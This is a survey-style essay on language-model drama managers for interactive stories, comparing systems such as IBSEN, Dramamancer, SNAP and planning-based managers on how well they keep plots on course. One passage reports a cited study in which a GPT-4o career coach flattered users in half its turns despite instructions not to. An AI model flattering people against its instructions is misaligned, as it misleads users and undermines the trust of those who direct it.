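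For the test story, a professional theatre writer adapted the end of Henrik Ibsen's play *Hedda Gabler*. Hedda is now a politician running for president. Her former lover Eilert has shot himself with a pistol she gave him, and she has to face the press about his death. A player can join as Edward Helson, a journalist. The script has seven acts with 14 objectives, each describing in a sentence or more what should happen next. The author also describes the characters and their relationships, but doesn't write their dialogue.

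### One question in a hotel lobby

In the first act, Hedda is supposed to chat with her husband George about old times. Helson walks into the lobby and asks for inside stories about Eilert's death. The program discards the director's current plan, as it does whenever a player's action doesn't complete the objective, and makes five calls to the language model:

1. The director reads the objective, the dialogue so far and notes on the characters. It writes an outline in which Hedda deflects the question with grace and authority.
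2. The director turns the outline into a short script with a speaker and a draft for each line. Hedda's draft is about honouring Eilert's legacy.
3. The director writes an instruction for Hedda's actor, telling it to move from Eilert's death to his achievements and giving keywords such as "Diplomatic". It leaves out the draft, because actors who saw the draft tended to repeat it word for word.
4. The actor reads the outline, the instruction, the recent dialogue and Hedda's relevant memories, and writes her line. She tells Helson that this is neither the time nor the place for such questions.
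5. The director rereads the dialogue and decides whether the objective is complete. It isn't, because Hedda and George haven't talked about the past for long enough.

Hedda has done what the director wanted, if rather less diplomatically. The program does check her line, but for faults such as refusing to answer, speaking for someone else or repeating an earlier line. If she had told Helson about the pistol, the line would probably have passed. Much of the apparent control in this exchange consists of requests:

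| Enforced by the program | Requested in a prompt |
|---|---|
| Objectives come up in the author's order | The outline leads to the current objective and stops there |
| A player's action triggers a new outline | The new outline suits what the player did |
| The next speaker in the script speaks next, unless the player steps in | The actor follows the instruction |
| From the fifth turn on, the director checks the objective after every turn | The director judges it correctly |
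| An objective ends after nine turns at the latest | The events in the objective have happened by then |

The one real guarantee in the left-hand column is that the play ends within 126 turns, whatever anyone says, because it has 14 objectives of at most nine turns each. But the program keeps to this limit by marking unfinished objectives as complete. If Helson keeps interrupting, Hedda and George may never have their chat, and the assistant will still come to fetch them. That does little harm in the lobby, but it would matter if the chat contained a clue that the player needed later.

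### How well the director judged its own scenes

Han and colleagues used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for the director and all the actors. They generated ten plays without a player, 785 turns in total, and the program had to end only 11 of the 140 objectives at the nine-turn limit. The director recognised 72 per cent of the objectives that human judges considered complete. When it declared an objective complete, the judges agreed 82 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 23 of the 129 objectives that ended normally were not complete, so the director's mistaken approvals moved the plot on about twice as often as the turn limit did.

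ChatGPT rated the plays from 1 to 4, giving averages of 2.96 for logic, 3.63 for coherence and 2.77 for consistent characters. Han and colleagues then generated five plays in which the director gave the actors no instructions. The averages fell only to 2.91, 3.57 and 2.70. With so few plays, differences this small could be due to chance. Perhaps the actors could tell from the dialogue what to do, or perhaps ChatGPT's ratings were too coarse to show the effect. Either way, the experiment gives little evidence that the instructions controlled much.

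The researchers also played Helson themselves in five playthroughs, which they describe but did not score. When Helson seldom spoke, the director usually got the scene back to its objective. When he spoke often, the director was less likely to do so within nine turns. In one playthrough, he told other journalists about the pistol before the press conference, and one of them later confronted Hedda with the rumour, although nobody had written a branch for that.

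### Letting the player change the plan

IBSEN's director can change how a scene reaches its objectives, but the objectives stay fixed. In *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues also let the director revise the plot. At regular intervals it reviews the player's behaviour and may change one unfinished plot item or add a new one. They call this *plot-based reflection*. They allowed only one change at a time because the model tended to introduce events that had little to do with the author's story.

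In their test story, adapted from *Detective Conan*, a typhoon strands a group of travellers at a railway station. Masako, who works there, knows that the stationmaster is an impostor planning a murder, but is too frightened to say so. When a player asked whether someone in the room scared her, the director gave her the new aim of passing on a cryptic warning. In another case, though, it had her hand over a warning that belonged to the next scene. When a player asked whether anyone liked tennis, it made the stationmaster mention a small tennis court that didn't exist.

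Ten volunteers and ten GPT-4o programs with awkward personalities each played three versions of the story. Six people rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. Reflection raised the score for the player's influence from 3.5 to 4.0, and the score for how well characters responded to the player's intentions from 3.3 to 4.0. These figures come from a hybrid design, in which one model played every character in the first scene and a director with separate actors took over afterwards. With separate actors throughout, the score for the pace of the story fell from 4.3 to 3.6. Wu and colleagues attribute this to information lost between the director and the actors.

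### Open-Theatre's memory and its single actor

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Theatre*, present a toolkit for building such dramas with any of these designs. They also add a design in which the director instructs one "global actor" that plays every character. They tested three designs on three stories, without human players. Language models with ten different personalities played the stories, and GPT-4o rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. With the toolkit's memory switched on, the results were:

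| Design | Consistent characters | Plot adherence | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 3.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| Director and separate actors | 4.6 | 4.0 | 40.6 |
| Director and one global actor | 4.3 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

The design with separate actors kept the characters most distinct but scored lowest on plot, and the player had to wait 40 seconds for a reply. The design without a separate director scored highest on plot, so dividing the work between a supervisor and several actors does not automatically give the author more control.

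Separate actors make secrets easier to protect, an advantage these scores don't measure. The program can leave Masako's secret out of the prompt for the actor that plays another traveller. That actor then can't reveal the secret unless it guesses it or the director passes it on. A global actor's prompt contains all the secrets, so the developer can only instruct it not to reveal them.

Open-Theatre's memory keeps basic facts, recent events, summaries of finished scenes and an archive of the original dialogue. To choose what to put in a prompt, it gives each memory a score:

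score = *P* × (relevance + importance)

Relevance measures how closely the memory matches the latest dialogue. Importance grows each time the system retrieves the memory, but has little weight in the score. *P* reduces the score of older material. For a line spoken *t* turns ago in the current scene, *P* = 1/(1 + 0.005*t*), and for a memory from *d* scenes away, *P* = 1/(1 + 0.25*d*). A line from 20 turns ago keeps 91 per cent of its score, and a memory from two scenes ago keeps 67 per cent.

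This could help with the guard who promised to bring a letter to the bridge at dawn. If the player mentions the bridge two scenes later, the system has a good chance of retrieving the promise. However, the system does not mark memories as true or false. If Oda claims to have burned the boat, it can retrieve that claim just as easily.

### HAMLET's props

*HAMLET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the director's work among several programs. Before the performance, language models invent the characters, plan each act backwards from its ending and list the props in each scene. During play, one program plans possible steps towards the next plot point, another checks whether the story has reached it, and a third intervenes if the story stalls for too long. A narrator, also a language model, decides whether physical actions succeed.

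In one published example, a person playing Hamlet keeps trying to stab Claudius, who isn't in the scene, and the narrator rejects each attempt. The plot requires Hamlet to stab Polonius, who is hiding behind a curtain. After a time limit, the system gives the player some guidance, and he stabs the curtain. A more stubborn player could ignore the guidance and still hold up the story.

When an AI actor proposes a physical action, ordinary code splits it into a subject, a verb and an object, and discards it if the object isn't on the list of things the actor can use. An actor therefore can't fire a rifle in a castle that contains only daggers, though it can still say that it has a rifle.

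Chen, Jiang and colleagues trained a judge on comparisons labelled by people to rate whole performances. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4.1. On 30 topics, the full system scored much better than a single GPT-4o prompt. People play characters in some of the published examples, but the ratings measure the quality of the drama, not whether human players would be harder to manage than AI actors.

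### Actors who don't follow direction

None of these four studies measures how often the actors followed the director's instructions. Wu and colleagues' score for pace and Xu and colleagues' score for plot adherence come closest, but a cooperative player can keep a story on course even if the actors ignore every instruction. *AdaMARP* (2026), a later role-playing system, uses a model to rate the actor and the program that manages the scene separately. This makes it easier to see which of them caused a problem, though the actor's rating covers much more than following instructions.

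The nearest measurement from 2026 comes from outside drama. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,930 turns of conversation between 185 people and a GPT-4o program that helped them think about their careers. The program kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a maximum length for replies. But it praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never challenged them gently, though it was supposed to. Much of a director's guidance is also about manner, and an actor could ignore an instruction such as "diplomatic" without anyone noticing.

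IBSEN also prompts each actor to follow its character's memory over the director's instruction when the two conflict. This protects consistency, since Hedda shouldn't forget the pistol just because the director has overlooked it. But it reverses the priority in *Haunt 2*, where the director's orders came before a character's own concerns. It may also let the player get around the director, because IBSEN summarises long conversations and stores the summaries as memories. If Helson keeps insisting that Hedda has promised him an interview, and a summary records the promise as fact, her actor has a reason to ignore a later instruction to refuse him.

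A developer could measure obedience by running the same scenes with and without the instruction:

effect of the instruction = *P*(done | instructed) − *P*(done | not instructed)

Suppose Hedda deflects Helson's question in 90 per cent of runs with the instruction and 80 per cent without it. The instruction then accounts for only ten percentage points of her apparent obedience. The director matters most when its instructions call for something the actor wouldn't have done anyway, so a useful test would include many such instructions.

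The director can bypass the actors by writing narration, which IBSEN adds to the script unchanged. If the director narrates Helson leaving the lobby, no actor can overrule it. *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method in social simulations, where a director adds a corrective event when the action departs from the storyline. Narration is less suitable for controlling what a character feels. IBSEN's director sometimes replaced Hedda's lines with descriptions of her trying to regain control of the situation, which Han and colleagues count among the system's faults.

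### Errors that director and actors share

Han and colleagues' script called for Hedda to be devastated when George decides to continue Eilert's research, but in one play she told him it was "wonderful news". Characters were often too positive, and switching to the stronger GPT-4 Turbo did not fix the problem. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training was responsible.

If so, a director based on the same model is badly placed to correct it. The chance that a mistake gets through is

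*P*(actor makes the mistake) × *P*(director misses it | actor made it)

Suppose the actor is too cheerful in 10 per cent of its lines, and the director overlooks one mistake in ten overall. If the director misses excessive cheerfulness at that same rate, 1 per cent of all lines will be wrong and uncorrected. But if its training also makes it accept cheerful lines as appropriate, it might miss nine in ten of these mistakes, leaving 9 per cent of lines wrong. A director that is accurate on average is therefore little help if it tends to miss the mistakes the actor makes.

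Wu and colleagues also used one model, GPT-4o, for both director and actors. Open-Theatre's tests relied mostly on GPT-4o, including for the judge, so a fault the model doesn't detect could go unnoticed in both the performance and the evaluation. None of these studies replaced only the director with a different model, so the size of the problem is unknown. Because a language model may favour its own writing, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write the scripts and three other models vote on which to use. This is a partial precaution, since models from different companies can still share tendencies from being trained on much of the same text, but their mistakes should overlap less.

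### Directing from the transcript

In one of IBSEN's plays, the assistant tells Hedda and George that the press conference is about to start. Hedda collects her things, and George says he will join her shortly. The next objective is for both of them to leave the lobby. The director has to infer from the dialogue whether George has left, whereas a game with a world state could look up where he is. A text-only play can tolerate some vagueness about this, but in a game where the player can see George still standing by the lift, deciding that he had left would be an obvious mistake.

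The tennis court in Wu and colleagues' story is a similar problem, because the director planned a line about a place without checking that it existed. *EvoSpark* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) accepts some characters that its models invent. When a model's text mentions a character who doesn't exist, the director checks that the name isn't a nickname for someone already in the story. If the newcomer fits the plot, the system creates a permanent character. This keeps the story consistent with what the models have written, but it works poorly for a game that has no animation or voice for the new character, or for an author who wants a fixed cast.

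A more reliable method is to restrict what the models can write. In *Authoring for Living Worlds*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) had language models write scenes for characters in a simulation built on *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. At first they explained the simulation's rules in the prompts. GPT-5 produced 45 complete scenarios in 50 attempts, but the simulation could run none of them. In 21, the model broke rules about a character's current state, for example by making a seated character sit down. In five, characters put down objects they had never picked up.

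The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, a set of tools that offered only the actions possible at that moment and rejected anything else with an explanation. The simulation ran 20 of 25 scenarios and crashed or stalled on the other five. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the 25 stories came from scenarios that the simulation had already performed. The test also had no player who could interfere. Even so, the result is strong evidence for putting rules about the world into code, because the first model broke rules that its prompt stated explicitly.

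A developer can restrict the director in the same way. In *EMPA* (2026), a system for testing empathy in conversation, the director can only choose from a fixed set of actions, such as releasing a memory or ending the conversation. It carries out these actions through program functions that record each decision. It also works from structured data instead of raw dialogue, but that data comes from another program's evaluation of the conversation and may be wrong.

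### What an author gets in return

These directors can respond to almost anything, whereas *Façade* often had to fall back on vague replies. When Helson shouts "W-Wait!" as the others are about to leave, IBSEN's assistant apologises and explains that they really must go. Wu and colleagues' characters can also steer an irrelevant remark back to the plot. When a player tells the detective that he is good at writing code, the detective wonders whether the boy means that the victim left a message. A reply like this may still be based on a misunderstanding, but it keeps the conversation going and gives the player something to think about.

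The saving in labour is just as large. Mateas and Stern had to write every line of *Façade*, whereas IBSEN needed 14 objectives and some character notes. HAMLET can start from a single sentence. But the author can no longer read the dialogue in advance, and has to spend some of the time saved on testing.

That is a reasonable trade-off for the chat in the lobby, where many conversations would serve the story equally well. The discovery of the pistol needs firmer control. An author could write a rule that triggers it at the right moment, and keep the pistol out of every other character's prompt until then. Hedda's actor would still know about the pistol, and Helson could still try to talk her into confessing.

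## Dramamancer: authored rules that steer a language model

Dramamancer is an open-source tool for making interactive stories, built mostly by researchers at Midjourney. An author could use it to write a rule like the one for Hedda's pistol. The author writes the rules in plain language, and a language model determines when they apply and generates everything that happens between those points.

Some of the same researchers had already tried the idea in a simpler system. In *Drama Llama* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they explain that ordinary storylets need logical conditions that are tedious to write and debug, and can only cover events the author thought of. Language models can respond to anything, but their stories tend to drift, and the models go along with almost everything the player suggests. The researchers wanted to use storylets to give these stories structure.

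### A condition, an instruction and an effect

*An Authoring Framework for LLM-Based Drama Managers* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a storylet as a condition, an instruction and optional effects. The condition is a plain-language description of a moment in the story. The instruction specifies what the model should make happen then. The effects are changes that ordinary code carries out, such as bringing a character on stage or moving to the next act.

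In an example from *Dramamancer* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the player is Jungwon, whose dog has recently died. If she expresses negative feelings, her companion Pyungsoo tries to soothe her and suggests going to the park. The same condition could cover the player typing that Jungwon is crying or that she can't look at the lead by the door. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) counts this as an advantage over fixed branches, but notes that the story's responsiveness depends on how the model interprets the text.

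*Design Techniques for LLM-Powered Interactive Storytelling* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of request that the program makes to the language model. After each player input, the program has the model identify which of the current scene's conditions the story now satisfies. It then has the model write the next line, supplying the story so far, the characters, the setting, and the instructions from any storylets that have fired. The model may carry out an instruction over several lines. It also chooses who speaks and when to pause for the player.

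A storylet can also be a *fallback*, which fires when a set number of turns pass without another storylet firing. This keeps the story moving if the player ignores what the author prepared.

### Six turns in a watchmaker's shop

Suppose the player is Nora, who has come to collect her grandfather's watch. Ilse, the watchmaker, has sold it to a collector called Brandt. The author writes three storylets for the scene:

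| Storylet | Condition | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | Nora shows that she knows the watch is gone | Ilse admits that she sold it to pay her rent | Brandt enters the shop |
| Departure | Nora leaves the shop | Ilse calls after her that she is sorry | The second act begins at the railway station |
| Receipt | Fallback after three turns | A receipt for the watch slips out of the order book | None |

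The author expects Nora to bargain with Brandt before she leaves. One playthrough might go like this:

| Turn | What Nora does | What fires | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the watch is ready | Nothing | Ilse says that old watches take time |
| 2 | Remarks that somebody else must be wearing it by now | Nothing, although Confession should | Ilse says that it is in the back room |
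| 3 | Asks to see the back room | Receipt | The receipt slips out |
| 4 | Reads it and accuses Ilse of selling the watch | Confession | Ilse admits it, and Brandt comes in |
| 5 | Threatens to leave and call the police | Departure, wrongly | Ilse apologises, and Nora is suddenly at the station |
| 6 | Offers Brandt money for the watch | Nothing | Brandt isn't there, so the model has to improvise |

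The missed trigger in turn 2 delays the confession by two turns. It also lets the model invent a hiding place for a watch that Ilse no longer has. By turn 4 the hiding place has become a lie, which suits a guilty watchmaker but would be a contradiction if Ilse were supposed to be honest. The fallback limits the damage by giving Nora another way to discover the sale.

The false trigger in turn 5 does more harm. The code changes the scene as the author specified, and because the program only checks conditions for the current scene, the shop's rules can no longer fire. Unless the author has written a way back, the player has lost the chance to bargain. A safer design would change the scene only when the player clicks on the door, which code can detect without interpreting text.

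Even an accurate model will produce false triggers, because it makes so many judgements. If a scene has five conditions and lasts 20 turns, the model makes 100 of them. Suppose it wrongly says yes 1 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false trigger is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The program could ask twice and require two yeses, but it would then miss more real triggers. That would be a good tradeoff for Departure, since a player who wants to leave can say so again.

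Drama Llama checks whether something has happened "in the script so far", so it has another chance to catch a missed trigger after the next line. Dramamancer's storylets fire when a condition has just been met, which should prevent late reactions to old remarks but makes a missed trigger harder to catch later.

Fallbacks are more dependable because they only require counting turns. But the count restarts whenever another storylet fires, so a false trigger can postpone the fallback. The 2025 version had events that fired after a fixed number of turns in a scene. An author could use these to guarantee that a story of four scenes, each lasting at most 12 turns, ends within 48 turns, as long as no scene leads back to an earlier one. As with IBSEN's turn limit, the story may end before the player has seen everything that matters.

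### What the developers have measured

None of the three Dramamancer papers reports how often the model misses a trigger or fires one wrongly, though Wang and colleagues list event-detection accuracy among the things worth evaluating. The 2025 paper, which accompanied a demonstration, mentions 15 stories by eight authors, and the later one reports that dozens of authors have used the tool. This is evidence that people can write stories with it, but little evidence of whether those stories stay on course.

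In a small study of Drama Llama, six experienced authors wrote stories with an average of three or four triggers each. Sun and colleagues asked them to mark whether each trigger had fired at a suitable time, but the paper gives no overall accuracy rate. Marking only the triggers that fired would also have missed those that should have fired but didn't. One author said that trigger detection did not work as expected and that keeping the triggers consistent took attention away from the rest of the story.

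### One model as manager and cast

In Dramamancer, the model that receives the instruction, which Wang and colleagues call the drama manager, also writes Ilse's lines, Brandt's lines and the narration. Unlike IBSEN, Dramamancer has no separate actors that could misinterpret the instruction or miss details when a director passes it on.

But this also means that no separate supervisor oversees the characters. The author's rules form an upper layer of control, and a language model decides when they apply. When the model checks the rules' conditions, it reads the dialogue only to decide which storylets should fire. If Ilse ignores the instruction to confess, or confesses to a murder instead, the published design has no step that rejects her line.

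The author can still protect a secret, such as Masako's, by keeping it out of the prompt. The model receives a storylet's instruction only after that storylet fires, so Ilse can't give away the unpaid rent in turn 1 if nothing else in the prompt mentions it. But a false trigger would release the secret early, and a player might cause one by typing that Nora remembers Ilse's confession from yesterday.

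Authors can also set the wording of important lines. Every scene opens with a line that the program displays exactly as written, and a storylet can play prewritten dialogue. The language model writes the rest, and its text can contradict what the program displays. For example, the program may show Brandt's portrait while Ilse acts as if she were alone.

### Orchid's stages and variables

Another way to keep a story in order is to arrange its stages in a graph. In *Orchid*, a framework from 2025, the writer gives each stage its own prompt and puts a plain-language condition on every arrow between stages. The program converts the story and the conditions into embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be similar when texts have related meanings. It then picks the condition most similar to the story, with staying in the current stage as one of the options.

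Similarity is a poor test of whether something has happened, because "Nora threatens to leave" and "Nora refuses to leave" are both very similar to "Nora leaves". Twelve authors tried the system, and accurate transitions were among the things they wanted most.

In *Orchid-Creator* (Wu, Kumyol and colleagues, 2026), a language model therefore fills in variables, such as whether the player has chosen to stay or how many questions they have asked. Code compares the values with thresholds that the story's author sets. In the demonstration story, players search a computer system for their lost identity, and their fifth question takes them to the second stage. If the story moves on too early, the author can check the variables to see why. But the model still does the counting, so it may count a remark as a question.

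Even if the model makes a mistake, the story can only follow arrows the author drew. Dramamancer's scenes give similar protection, but the storylets within a scene can fire in any order.

Twenty people made stories with Orchid-Creator, AI Dungeon and Twine, a tool for writing branching stories by hand. They were significantly more satisfied with their control in Orchid-Creator than in AI Dungeon, but rated the three tools about equally for coherence. In a separate study, eight participants rated the variables 4.5 out of 5, although four complained that the model confused the characters' personalities. Neither study measured how often the transitions were correct.

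### SNAP hides the scenes to come

*SNAP* (Bang, Kim and Oh, 2026) divides an existing story into *cells* of about ten sentences. For each cell, GPT-4o writes five candidate plans, and the program keeps the one with the best combined score for matching the story, connecting its steps and suiting the characters. The model that speaks to the player receives this plan and a summary of the previous cell, but not the later scenes. When the cell is complete, a special marker moves the story to the next cell.

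If the player says something that strays from the plan, the model briefly responds to it and then returns to the plan. In a story about SpongeBob delivering a pizza, for example, the player suggests taking a taxi. Squidward replies that their boss wouldn't want to pay for one, so they have to take the boat.

Bang and colleagues tested the system on 13 plots, with one program playing the user and GPT-4o rating the conversations from 1 to 5:

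| Quality | SNAP | SNAP without cells | GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of time and place | 4.51 | 3.71 | 3.82 |
| Little repetition | 3.80 | 3.04 | 3.17 |
| Information revealed at the right time | 3.38 | 3.55 | 2.50 |
| Keeping direction after a diversion | 4.78 | 4.85 | 4.91 |

Dividing the story into cells clearly improved continuity and reduced repetition. It did not improve the timing of revelations, even though hiding future events was one of its main purposes. The plans seem to have handled the timing. The test may also have been difficult for cells, because the plots came from existing works that GPT-4o could have read about in training, so it might have known the endings even when the prompt left them out. Cells might work better for an original story.

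The result in the last row reversed when people played. Twenty-three students tried the pizza story with both systems and rated SNAP 4.39 for keeping direction, against 3.26 for GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt, though some found SNAP restrictive. In the automatic test of the same story, GPT-4o had scored slightly higher, with 4.89 against 4.68. Bang and colleagues think that programs talking to each other are too cooperative to produce the diversions that real players attempt. The students and GPT-4o may also have applied the scale differently, but it is hard to test how well a manager handles diversions if the player never attempts any.

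### The milestones in ChatRPG v3

ChatRPG v3 is a language-model game master for a single player. It converts a written adventure into a graph of milestones, each of which opens only after the player meets certain conditions. For example, the player may have to defeat a wolf and find some tracks before the story can reach the ruins. Each turn, one model checks whether the player's action is allowed, another updates the milestones if it is, and a third narrates the result.

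Twelve people played an adventure about a brewery infested with rats. Nearly all the required events took place, but only about half of the playthroughs included optional material. The players also compared ways of turning down an unsuitable action. On a scale from −3 to 3 for appropriateness, they gave a flat refusal an average of −2.03 and showing what the action would lead to an average of 2.19. The way a manager enforces a limit can therefore greatly change its effect on the player.

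The narrator sometimes named important characters before the story had introduced them. Unlike the model in SNAP, it is given the later milestones, and the checking model examines only the player's actions. The developers argue that checking the narration as well would add little, since both models have the same information. That seems too pessimistic, because a model can reveal a secret while writing a scene and still recognise the mistake when asked whether the finished text contains that secret.

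### Trying out rules on simulated players

Authors have trouble finding such faults themselves because they know how the story is supposed to go. One author told Wang, Sun and colleagues (*Elsewise*, 2026) that he deliberately triggered the important plot points when testing a story, which a real player might not do. Elsewise has a language model play the story as several types of player, then shows the author what happened.

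The author chooses something to track, such as how courageous the main character is. A model labels every round of every playthrough, for example as "not courageous", "partially courageous" or "courageous". The program groups rounds with the same round number and label, and draws lines between the groups. The resulting chart looks like an ordinary branching plot, except that the branches come from the playthroughs. Marks on the chart show where each rule fired.

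Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a children's story about a duckling and a bullying goose. The author writes a rule that the other ducks join in if the duckling stands up to the goose, but the rule hardly ever fires. The chart shows that the mother discourages the duckling in almost every round, so the author rewrites her description. The author later discovers that the duckling can also be happy without showing courage, by moving to another pond, and adds a rule in which the duckling realises that it must stay. In Dramamancer's terms, this rule is an instruction without an effect, so it works only if the model follows it.

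Twelve people wrote stories with Elsewise and with a version in which they could test a story only by playing it themselves. They rated how well they could anticipate what players would experience on a seven-point scale, and the median was 6 with Elsewise and 3.5 without it. For control, the medians were 6 and 4, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. No real players tried the finished stories, so it is unknown whether the writers' greater confidence was justified.

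The authors saw an average of about 54 rounds with Elsewise and 17 with the other version. Each simulated playthrough lasted five rounds, so 54 rounds is about 11 of them. A fault that occurs in one playthrough in ten has about a 31 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 11. Running hundreds of playthroughs would solve that problem, but if the simulated players are as cooperative as those in SNAP's test, they may never try the things that cause the worst faults.

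## Little Red Riding Hood: managers compared on one story

IBSEN, SNAP and Dramamancer ran on different stories, so their results can't show which kind of manager controls a story best. Two papers from November 2026 keep the story fixed and change only the manager. Clerc and colleagues, mainly at the Université de technologie de Compiègne, ran each manager through 100 sessions with the language model GPT-5 mini as the player. The model also handled the managers' language tasks, such as interpreting what the player typed.

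The player is the hunter. Little Red Riding Hood has a cake for her grandmother, and the wolf may eat Red or her grandmother. The story ends when the world state contains the fact (granny, inInventory, cake). Before that, the author wants the story to pass through an island, the same kind of waypoint that the Automated Story Director used, in which the hunter kills the wolf while Red or her grandmother is still in its belly. If he shoots the wolf before it eats anyone, events that depend on the rescue can no longer happen, and the plot can get stuck with the cake undelivered.

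### What the four measures count

Clerc and colleagues calculate three rates for each session and average them:

acceptance rate = proposals applied unchanged / proposals the player made

event rate = system events / all operations carried out

islands rate = authored waypoints crossed / authored waypoints in the story

The fourth measure, the completion rate, is the share of sessions that reach the goal. The four measures indicate player agency, the manager's control, author intent and robustness, in that order.

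Suppose the hunter makes five proposals. The manager applies two and answers the other three with events, such as the wolf setting off for the cottage. The acceptance rate is 2/5 and the event rate is 3/5. Both rates are the same whether the manager refused a greeting or a shot at the wolf. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptance rate measures only the freedom to act, not how much an action changed the story or how the player felt about it.

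### Permissive, scripted and blocking managers

*Analysing the Narrative Paradox* compares three managers. The permissive manager looks for an authored action that matches what the player typed. If there is none, the language model writes a new operation with its own preconditions and effects. The scripted manager accepts only authored actions and usually responds to anything else with an event. The blocking manager uses the same script, but first works out which state an action would lead to and refuses the action if that state is "problematic".

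| Measure | Permissive | Scripted | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Event rate | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Islands rate | 0.42 | 0.61 | Not reported |
| Completion rate | 0.41 | 0.88 | Not reported |

The permissive manager, which let the player do almost anything, finished fewer than half of its stories. The scripted manager finished 88 per cent but rejected nearly nine in ten proposals. Clerc and colleagues conclude that improving some properties makes others worse, and that the most interesting designs lie somewhere in the middle.

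The blocking manager doesn't fit that conclusion very well. It has a much higher event rate than the scripted manager and accepts a larger share of proposals, even though it applies the same script plus an extra filter. The paper doesn't explain this. The two managers may put the hunter in different situations. A living wolf probably gives him more scripted things to do than a dead one, so a manager that blocks the early shot may be able to accept more of his later proposals.

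### The cake in the river

Clerc and colleagues left two cells empty because they consider the blocking manager's scores "maximal by construction". They write that it enforces passage through the island and blocks every transition to a problematic state. Whether this amounts to a guarantee depends on the meaning of "problematic", which here covers only dead ends in a narrow sense, where no operation applies. Planning research normally uses a broader sense of dead end, as in *The FF Planning System* (2011).

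Suppose the author adds an action that lets the hunter throw Red's cake into the river, and no operation can produce another cake. Red can still walk to the cottage, the wolf can still eat her, and the hunter can still cut her out. Because these operations still apply, the state isn't problematic and the blocking manager accepts the throw, even though the grandmother can now never get her cake. Looking one step ahead therefore doesn't exclude states that allow further moves but from which the goal can't be reached. The published simulation stops only at a goal or at a state with no exits, so this session would never end if the characters could keep walking about.

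The manager can also let the story enter a state whose only available operation leads to a problematic state. It allows this because one operation is still available, but it must then either block that operation, which leaves the story no way to continue, or allow it and let the story reach the problematic state.

The claim about the island also needs an extra rule. One of the paper's example playthroughs reaches the goal without crossing the island, so blocking problematic states can't be enough to enforce the rescue. The manager would also have to reject anything that makes the rescue impossible, but the description of how it chooses operations includes no such test.

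However, an earlier paper, *Modeling Interactive Narrative Systems* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2025), tested a similar blocking manager on a small graph of the same story, with made-up probabilities for the player's choices, and it completed all 100 simulated sessions. So did a manager that accommodated the wolf's early killing by sending a fairy to revive it. Looking one step ahead is enough to keep the player from ruining a story if every way of ruining it ends in a state with no exits. The perfect score then depends on how the story's graph is built, and if an author adds a river, the manager may fail some sessions without the author noticing.

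A manager can get the guarantee for any story by checking the whole graph before play, as story-graph pruning does, and then refusing any operation that leads to a state from which the goal can't be reached. Unlike pruning, this restricts the player as well as the characters, so the hunter couldn't throw the cake away. Both methods need a complete list of operations before play, so neither works with the permissive manager, which keeps writing new ones.

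### Searching for a way out

Another option is to let the hunter get stuck and then repair the story. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, start with an open manager that resembles the permissive one, except that it sometimes sets the player's proposal aside and triggers a random event. They then add a repair procedure based on Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations. As long as any operation applies, the manager behaves exactly like the open one. When none does, it follows these steps:

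1. It makes a working copy of the stuck state, which becomes the root of a tree.
2. It moves down the tree, choosing the most promising branch at each point, until it reaches a state where it hasn't yet tried its full quota of next events.
3. It asks the language model for plausible next events in ordinary sentences, picks one, and has the model turn it into an operation with preconditions and effects.
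4. It applies the event to the copy and plays out a few random continuations of limited length. If any of them reaches the goal, the event earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
5. It adds the reward to the totals of every event on the path and starts again from the root.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, it reads off the best sequence, mainly by how often the search visited each event.
7. It adds those events to the real game and carries them out in order, stopping if the preconditions of one of them don't hold.

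To choose a branch in step 2, the search gives each event a score:

score = *R*/*n* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

*R* is the event's total reward, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has visited the state before it, and *c* sets how strongly the search favors events it has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited the stuck state ten times. It has tried "a fairy revives the wolf" eight times with four rewards, and "a second wolf comes out of the forest" twice with none. The fairy scores 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04 and the second wolf scores 0 + 1.07 = 1.07. The search therefore tries the second wolf again, in case the first two failures were bad luck.

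The table gives the results for the open manager, the version with repair, and a third design in which the characters act on their own. Each score except agency combines two measures. For example, robustness combines the completion rate with the share of turns in which the chosen operation could be carried out.

| Property | Open | With repair | Autonomous characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
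| Manager's control | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author intent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Repair raised the completion rate from 0.52 to 0.80, a difference far too large to be chance in 100 sessions. It also cut player agency from 0.44 to 0.27, because the manager takes over whenever the story is stuck. In the published algorithm, the repair ignores what the player has just typed. A less intrusive version could first try to turn the player's command into a new operation, as the open manager does on other turns, and start the search only if that failed. A player who, as the hunter, has shot the wolf too early might still have a good idea about what to do next.

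Author intent did not rise with completion, perhaps because the reward in step 4 depends only on reaching the goal, which is that the grandmother has a cake. A continuation in which a passing baker gives her one would earn the full reward without any rescue. An author who cares about the rescue would have to reward continuations that include it.

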